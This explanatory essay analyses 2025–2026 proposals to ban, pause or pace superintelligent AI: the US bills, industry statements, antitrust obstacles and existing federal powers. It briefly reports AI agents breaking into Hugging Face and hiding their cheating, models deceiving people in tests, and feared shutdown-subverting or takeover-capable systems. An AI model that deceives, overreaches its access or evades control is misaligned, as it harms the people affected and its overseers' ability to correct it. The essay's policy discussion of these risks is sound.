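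The other way is to ask a large number of researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Different groups received different versions of the question. The median answer was 5 percent when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10 percent when it was humans being unable to control future AI systems. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such a catastrophe, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Mentioning control seems to have made people think of a danger they had otherwise discounted.

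The wording made an even larger difference to forecasts. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, by 2116.

A law could define consensus as nine in ten researchers putting the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. Researchers were far from this in 2023, when at least 38 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more under every version of the question. A looser rule would be easier to manipulate. If the law required only a median of 5 percent or less, the 2023 answers would have met it on the general question but not on the one about control, so whoever wrote the questionnaire would have decided whether the ban ended.

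The survey is also old for this field, and it didn't ask whether superintelligence would be built "safely and controllably". A survey for this purpose would need fixed wording, agreed before anyone knew the answers, and a rule about whose answers counted.

### What would count as public buy-in?

Around the time of the statement, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to a reader's summary posted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, which the pollsters described as fast and unregulated development.

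The poll is fairly strong evidence that Americans had not accepted superintelligence in 2025. Thezvi takes the 64 percent as agreement with the statement. But the figure combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof with people who would refuse it forever, and these groups would vote differently once scientists said they were satisfied. The label "unregulated" for the status quo also matters. Supporters of rapid development would not choose that word, and more than 5 percent of people would surely have been in favor if the question had been about letting American companies innovate.

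A poll on lifting the ban would need a different question, such as whether people wanted a particular developer to go ahead now that scientists thought it safe. Their answers would depend on how much they trusted the scientists. In a 2025 study, the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. So experts could be convinced that going ahead was safe long before the public was.

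The statement doesn't specify which public's support it requires, how strong that support must be, or how long it must last. Americans could favor building a superintelligence while most people elsewhere opposed it, and one built in Texas would affect everyone. A referendum would give a clearer answer than a poll, but few countries hold national ones often, and the United States has never held one. An elected legislature is the usual substitute, and members of the US Congress have tried to turn the demand into law.

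### A moratorium on data centers

Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on March 25, 2026. The bill quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Its opening findings reproduce the 2025 sentence almost in full, but the quotation from the 2023 letter omits lines from the middle, including the condition that people build powerful AI only once "we are confident" about its effects. The bill's test includes neither that condition nor the two in the 2025 statement.

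The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers sites that companies use to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The bill would not forbid any training run, so companies could keep training models in the data centers they already had. Total computing power would stay roughly level while algorithms improved, so models would continue to become more capable, but more slowly.

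The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes the moratorium as one of unspecified length. It would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies in place to prevent AI from displacing them
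- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This makes it unusually clear that Congress would decide, and its vote would not require scientists to agree. The vote for local communities is a kind of public buy-in, but it covers only a building in their area, not what companies train there.

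The conditions on the list can't bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium with a single line and ignore all of them. Voters could still use the list to decide what to demand in exchange for ending it. Much of the list has little to do with whether AI can be controlled, so a company that had completely solved the safety problem would still have to wait for a law on job losses.

To deal with foreign competition, Sanders's bill would also forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would at first cut off most American allies as well as China. It would put pressure on countries that depend on American hardware and give other countries a reason to make their own.

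### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also ban the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them.

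In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar add that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

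The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold and the same number PauseAI used in 2024. A training run of this size takes about 12 days on 25,000 AI chips. Every large AI company can train at this scale, so the pause would stop most new frontier models, and probably many well behind the frontier.

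After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Much like PauseAI's agency, the department would review a project before and after the model was built, but it would answer to one country's president.

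### Would existing models be illegal?

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in several ways. Their September 3 summary includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes it as systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under the bill's text, as Stan reports it, a system counts only if it outperforms humans. Casar gave another version in an interview, recorded in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. These differences are large enough to decide whether the most capable models of late 2026 are legal.

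| Where the wording appears | What it covers | Leading models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not covered |
| Sponsors' summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | Probably covered |
| Bill text, in Stan's account | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Depends on which people and which tasks |
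| Bill text, alternative definition | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Probably not covered, but no accepted test exists |
| Casar's interview | AI beyond human ability to control or turn off | Not covered in normal use |

Whether a model exceeds human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent on MMLU, the exam that PauseAI once used as a limit. The exam's creators found that people without special training scored about 35 percent and estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90. GPT-4 therefore already exceeded the performance of ordinary people across a broad range of domains. It fell slightly short of the experts, but later models have passed them too.

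An exam covers only part of human thinking, and the models of 2026 still fail at some things that most people find easy. But the sponsors' summary requires only a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could easily assemble one from law, programming, mathematics and medicine. The change from "match or exceed" to beating humans in "most" domains narrows the bill. A company could now argue that its model only equals a good professional, or that the prosecutor's list leaves out too much. Somebody would have to write an official list of domains and choose the people to compare models with before a company could know whether the bill covers its model.

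Under this definition, developers would have to guess what could bring a 20-year sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the bill would be open to such a challenge. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and under the bill training it would already be the crime. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help the sponsors here, because an engineer knows whether he is building a bomb. A cautious company would train only models that fell far short of the definition. Supporters of the ban might consider that an advantage, since it would leave a margin for error, but the size of the margin would depend on the advice of each company's lawyers.

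A different clause may pose more of a problem for existing models. According to Roll Call, Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes the ability to self-modify more mildly, as a warning sign. If the clause does ban such systems, frontier models already fall under it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in the summer's attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite. Researchers have also got many other models to deceive people in tests.

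Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. To reconcile this with the clause, the department would have to read "deceive" narrowly, perhaps as deceiving people without being told to, or about something serious. It could also order a developer to remove the ability. That is hard because a model uses much the same skills to mislead a user as to write a detective story or explain how a fraud works.

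Destroying a model only requires erasing its weights, which is technically simple while the developer has the only copies but impossible once anyone has published or stolen them. Erasing a model by mistake would be expensive, so a company would want to appeal before the department erased it. The Constitution would protect developers from prison for training a model before the law existed, but probably not for continuing to offer it afterward.

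### Who could end the ban and the pause?

The bill sets no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence, so even unanimous agreement among scientists would not end it. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, under which scientific consensus and public support might eventually allow a ban to be lifted.

A "permanent" ban would still last only until Congress repealed it. Repeal would normally take a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so it would be as hard as passing the ban. But Congress would not have to consult scientists or the public first. If it feared losing to China, it could repeal the ban in a week, during the kind of race that the signatories of 2025 wanted to prevent.

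According to Stan, the pause on other advanced systems would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. MeriTalk, covering the first announcement, had reported that Congress would establish the rules. Giving the task to a department is quicker and brings in more expertise, but it moves the decision to the executive branch. The president would nominate the department's head, subject to Senate confirmation.

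It is unclear who would certify that the department was fully staffed, and federal agencies rarely are. The Department of Homeland Security started work about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. The new department would have to recruit AI experts, whom companies pay far more. Writing federal rules often takes more than a year, even at an established agency. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and publishing undemanding rules.

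Either way, the pause could end without any progress on making AI safe. The condition is at least achievable, unlike the guarantee in PauseAI's plan, and it is easier to check than a scientific consensus. The bill provides for a board of AI experts, but the board would only advise. Much would depend on what the rules required, which the bill leaves mostly to the department.

### Testing without a ban

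Three weeks before the 2025 statement, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed a milder measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests advanced AI systems for dangers such as deceiving their operators or escaping control. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights.

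Hawley and Blumenthal's program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, though the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be outside the program, while Sanders and Casar would forbid anyone to train it during their pause.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without taking part in the tests, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But the developer would not have to pass the tests. The government would give it a report on the risks, and the developer could release the model immediately afterward, whatever the report found. It could also use the model internally during the tests, because "deploy" means giving access to people outside the developer's custody. Its duty to cooperate, however, would begin when it took steps to start a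 training run.

Hawley and Blumenthal also define superintelligence, which LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes as systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking across most domains, and possibly modify themselves to get around human control. The words "match or exceed" are much less harmful here than in the summary by Sanders and Casar, because a system that meets the definition is studied and no one is imprisoned for it.

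Congress would still decide whether such systems may exist. It would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates every year. The Energy Department would have to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas Sanders and Casar's ban would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

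Unlike a ban alone, this program could supply some of the evidence needed for a scientific consensus. But it would be slow, and a dangerous model might arrive before Congress had acted on the first plan. Much of the testing would also be classified, so officials with clearance might learn a great deal about a model's safety while most scientists, unable to see the results, had no better basis for agreement than before. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Hawley himself called the bill "pretty modest".

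### Supporters, critics and prospects

Sanders and Casar argue that they are holding AI companies to promises the companies made. According to the September 3 press release, Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. In each case the company itself decides whether it has reached that point. Casar told reporters that no other industry works on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That claim is a little too broad, but it is true of aircraft and medicines.

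Some people inside the companies agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote two of the 2023 treaty proposals, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) on the day the sponsors released the text. The article urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

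The main objection is that the United States would be stopping alone. Roll Call reports that people in the technology industry, among others, have resisted a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Donald Trump said that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The sponsors respond that the new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, with export controls as another tool.

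That answer is weaker for the pause than for the ban. The pause would start at once, and the agreements would come later if they came at all. Creating a department and writing its rules would probably take longer than the six months or so that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. American companies would lose less in the short run under the ban on superintelligence, because they would give up nothing they can already sell, provided the definition excludes existing models.

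Some critics of the bill share its sponsors' concern about superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave the sponsors credit for taking the issue seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On that view, the bill has the right aim but should come after such a deal.

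None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee in September 2025 and S. 4214 to the same committee in March 2026, and neither had gone further by mid-2026, according to LegisLetter and CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Raw Story reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, is content to let the companies police themselves. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described S. 4214 as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no number yet when its sponsors released it, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

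## What did AI companies ask of governments in 2026, and what did governments answer?

While the bills in Congress stalled, three requests came from within the AI industry. Between June and September 2026, first Anthropic, then more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to help slow AI development or to prepare for slowing it. None of them asked for a halt, and by early December no government had ordered one, although the United States had already taken a finished model out of use for weeks.

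### An option to pause

The earliest request is in *When AI builds itself*, a June 4 Anthropic blog post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. The post starts with Anthropic's own records of how much AI development its Claude models now do. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

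Claude is less good at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. These figures all come from the company, and some depend on Claude judging Claude's work, but they explain the request. If AI systems could build their successors without human help, small faults in one model might grow with each generation, until people lost control of systems they no longer understood.

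Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but doesn't propose using it now. It expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that a single company could pause immediately, but thinks this would accomplish much less and would mainly change which company led.

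The hard part of a pause is verifying it. Anthropic writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, while Scher and colleagues think even a determined state would struggle to hide its biggest data centers. Both can be right, because a satellite can show a data center but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. Anthropic plans to research ways to check this. It notes that arms-control treaties took decades to develop the inspections and trust they needed, and it doesn't think the world has that long.

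Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all three open. Until someone settles them, any frontier developer would in effect be able to veto a pause, since Anthropic expects to stop only if the others do.

Some reporters read the post as a demand to stop. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American reported more accurately that Anthropic said companies should be ready to slow down.

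### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on July 28, makes only one request, which is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The week before, news had come out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Like Anthropic, the signatories want preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter's full text (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), thinks so many people could sign because it asks only for preparation. An employee who considered a slowdown premature could still agree that somebody should work out how to carry one out.

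The number of signatures had passed 1,200 within a day. A count that Mowshowitz quotes from the evening of July 28, using LinkedIn figures for the size of each company, shows how unevenly they were spread:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3 percent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9 percent |

These shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz, only SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, was conspicuously absent.

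The signatories describe the danger as AI capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but they give no measure of when that has happened. They write that industry, government and society at large may need to buy time, without saying which of them would decide to do so. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that the company had said decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes instead of being left to individual laboratories, and that he strongly agreed.

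OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. The company still hadn't said how anyone would recognize that point, which it had also left vague in the remark that the Future of Life Institute quoted in 2023.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might make possible. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, which are among the things the signatories want time for, would help much against a self-improving superintelligence. He objects to how the statement describes the risk, but a government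 that shared his view would still need most of the tools the signatories want, because a ban must be verified as much as a slowdown.

On August 4, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". This went further than the signatories, who had asked only for tools.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Six weeks after signing the employees' statement, Amodei decided that preparing was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he writes that AI companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gives is that AI had been noticeably speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other is the July incident, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over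 the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Nora Belrose made nearly the same objection that year. Amodei thinks a pause makes sense now because current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk.

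His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way.
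- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Altman had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

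The plan gives the first decisions to companies and brings governments in later. An embedded evaluator can report that a company is training a model recklessly but can't stop the run. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this lets the industry police itself.

| | *When AI Builds Itself* | *Pacing the Frontier* | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An option to slow or pause, with verification | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | Slower progress now |
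| Who would decide to slow down | Left open, though the leading developers would have to agree | Left open | Companies in democracies with their governments' support, then governments worldwide |
| Trigger | Left open | Progress that outruns understanding and control, with no measure given | Already reached, in Amodei's judgment |

### Could the companies agree among themselves?

A company may slow down on its own, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. That section forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers benefit when companies compete to improve their products, and they lose that benefit if the companies agree to compete less.

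This reading of the law is plausible. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big car makers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. A good motive isn't necessarily a defense. When an association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, it argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

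Much safety cooperation would still be lawful. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm to competition, so they would probably allow a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A limit on how quickly each company may improve its models is much riskier legally, because the companies would be agreeing to compete less. Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies includes both. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a new law, so the employees' statement is legally safer than a pact.

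Amodei recognized the problem and wanted the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. They probably had partly different measures in mind, since a company needs no permission to admit evaluators or spend more on safety. But a suspicious lawyer could read the exchange as one executive proposing to coordinate and another saying he was willing to go ahead without legal protection.

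On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development at the expense of people who pay for chatbots (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply.

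The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and under a 2007 Supreme Court decision even similar conduct isn't enough without facts that point to an agreement. The suit could still discourage the companies from coordinating, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the damages. It also makes conditional promises awkward, such as Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too. The condition makes sense for a company worried about losing its lead, but if a rival accepted it, the exchange would look a lot like a contract.

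The companies meanwhile approached Congress and federal regulators. Amodei had described the waiver he wanted as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies wanted protection from smaller competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since an agreement among the leaders to limit the pace of development might well preserve their ranking.

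Lawyers outside the companies were also doubtful about an exemption, though for less hostile reasons. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says he thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

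Existing US law offers companies some protection against antitrust suits. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but a favorable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase production, and nobody knows whether a court would accept one meant to slow AI progress. The president would also have to want such an agreement, and the current administration probably doesn't, given its talk of moat-digging.

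State politicians can't easily give AI companies antitrust protection. On September 3, Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of three state AI laws, issued a joint statement urging the companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. But a state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy that displaces competition and actively supervises the result, and a joint statement by legislators doesn't meet either condition.

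An American waiver would also leave European law unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one. The European Commission stopped granting advance exemptions for individual agreements in 2004, so companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine them up to a tenth of their worldwide sales.

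### Declarations abroad

Other governments responded mainly with declarations. Finland and Norway led an international call on September 21. The UN Security Council held a briefing on AI, and the Paris Call followed on November 9, but none of these ordered a pause.

Companies train most frontier models in the United States and China, beyond the reach of other countries' laws. The Security Council could bind every UN member by passing a resolution, but the United States and China can each veto one. Without a resolution, the strongest measure open to European governments is probably the kind of market ban that Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants.

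### What did Washington answer?

The employees addressed their request to the US government, but President Donald Trump rejected international governance of AI. He told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His opposition would make it hard to build an international effort to pace development.

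His administration had nevertheless taken a small step during a Chinese state visit in September, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't slow AI development, but it may be more useful than the declarations, because governments that want to verify a pause will need some way to tell each other when something has gone wrong.

In the United States, Trump signed an order in June on reviewing AI models before release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Axios describes, asked for government power to block or reverse releases. He published it on June 10, six days after Anthropic's post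 about an option to pause. At that time, Amodei wanted officials to make the final decision on whether the public could use a model, while Anthropic left open who should decide whether anyone trained it.

The largest American response came on September 29, when the companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term. The Accord is therefore not a counterpart to the bans on superintelligence that campaigners and some members of Congress want.

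*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed on deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due, though the auditors will presumably need that time to get started.

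Amodei credits the Accord with recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it includes little else that he asked for in September. Auditors could establish whether a company follows its own procedures, which would help verify a slowdown if there were one. But the Accord sets no limit on the rate of progress, and an auditor who found something alarming would have no legal power to stop a training run. That decision would rest with the company or an official with the authority to intervene.

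### Powers the US government already has

The government has already restricted finished models without a law written for that purpose. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for weeks in 2026. The rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted.

Export law can stop Americans from using an American model. Sending controlled software or technical data abroad can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. An AI company has customers in many countries and many foreign engineers, so it may find it easier to switch a model off than to separate the permitted users from the forbidden ones.

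The Commerce Department, which runs most of these controls, can also act fast. It can tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, as it told Nvidia in 2022 about selling certain AI chips to China. It doesn't have to publish a rule for comment first, and Congress has exempted most of its export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Campaigners who want an official with the power to say no might like this arrangement, but they would be less happy with the test, which is based on national security and foreign policy. A model that nobody could reliably control might fail that test, but so might a harmless one that the president wanted to keep from a rival country.

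The suspension also did not require anyone to erase the weights of the models, which Anthropic had trained before the controls took effect. Stopping training would be harder. Suppose a company in Texas plans a very large training run on chips it already owns and intends to use the model only for its own research. The president thinks the run is dangerous and wants to prevent it.

Export controls are a poor fit, because the company isn't exporting anything. The Commerce Department could make it harder for the company's foreign engineers to work on the project by requiring licenses for the technology they see. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so this might delay the run considerably, but the company could continue with American staff. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and might have a case if the company had publicly promised to pause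 and then failed to. Without such a promise, the agency would have trouble showing that an unreleased model had injured any consumer.

The Defense Production Act looks more promising. The president can use it to demand information from companies, as Joe Biden did in October 2023 when he required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. With a reporting requirement, the president would at least learn about the run in Texas, but he could not refuse permission for it. The act also lets a president put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. Lawyers could argue that this power lets him assign all the company's chips to defense work, leaving none for the run. That would be a novel use of a law meant to increase production, and a court might well reject it. Congress also has to renew this part of the act periodically.

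A president can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power could cover a foreign investor in a training run or a foreign customer for it, but it would not obviously cover an American company using its own chips and money. If the president simply ordered such a company to stop, the company would cite the 1952 Supreme Court decision that made Harry Truman return the country's steel mills, which he had seized during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

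A determined president might still succeed in delaying a training run. Companies depend on the government for contracts, permits and goodwill, and an executive who got a call from the White House might postpone the run without asking which statute applied. A company that refused, though, would have a good chance of winning in court. The US government may have more legal power to slow a training run in Shanghai than one in Texas, because export controls limit the chips that developers in other countries can buy.

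### A speed limit in law

A new law could fill the gap, and Amodei outlined one at the end of November. By then he had also become more firmly opposed to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development both "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June his company had said it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since one can want the option without wanting to use it, but it is harder to ask governments to spend money and diplomatic effort on an option that one considers infeasible.

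Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. The law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for harm, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

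The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a company to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

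The length of the wait makes a large difference. If each model may help to build its successor only after a wait of w days, then even if building the successor took no time at all, the number of generations in a year could not exceed:

365 / w

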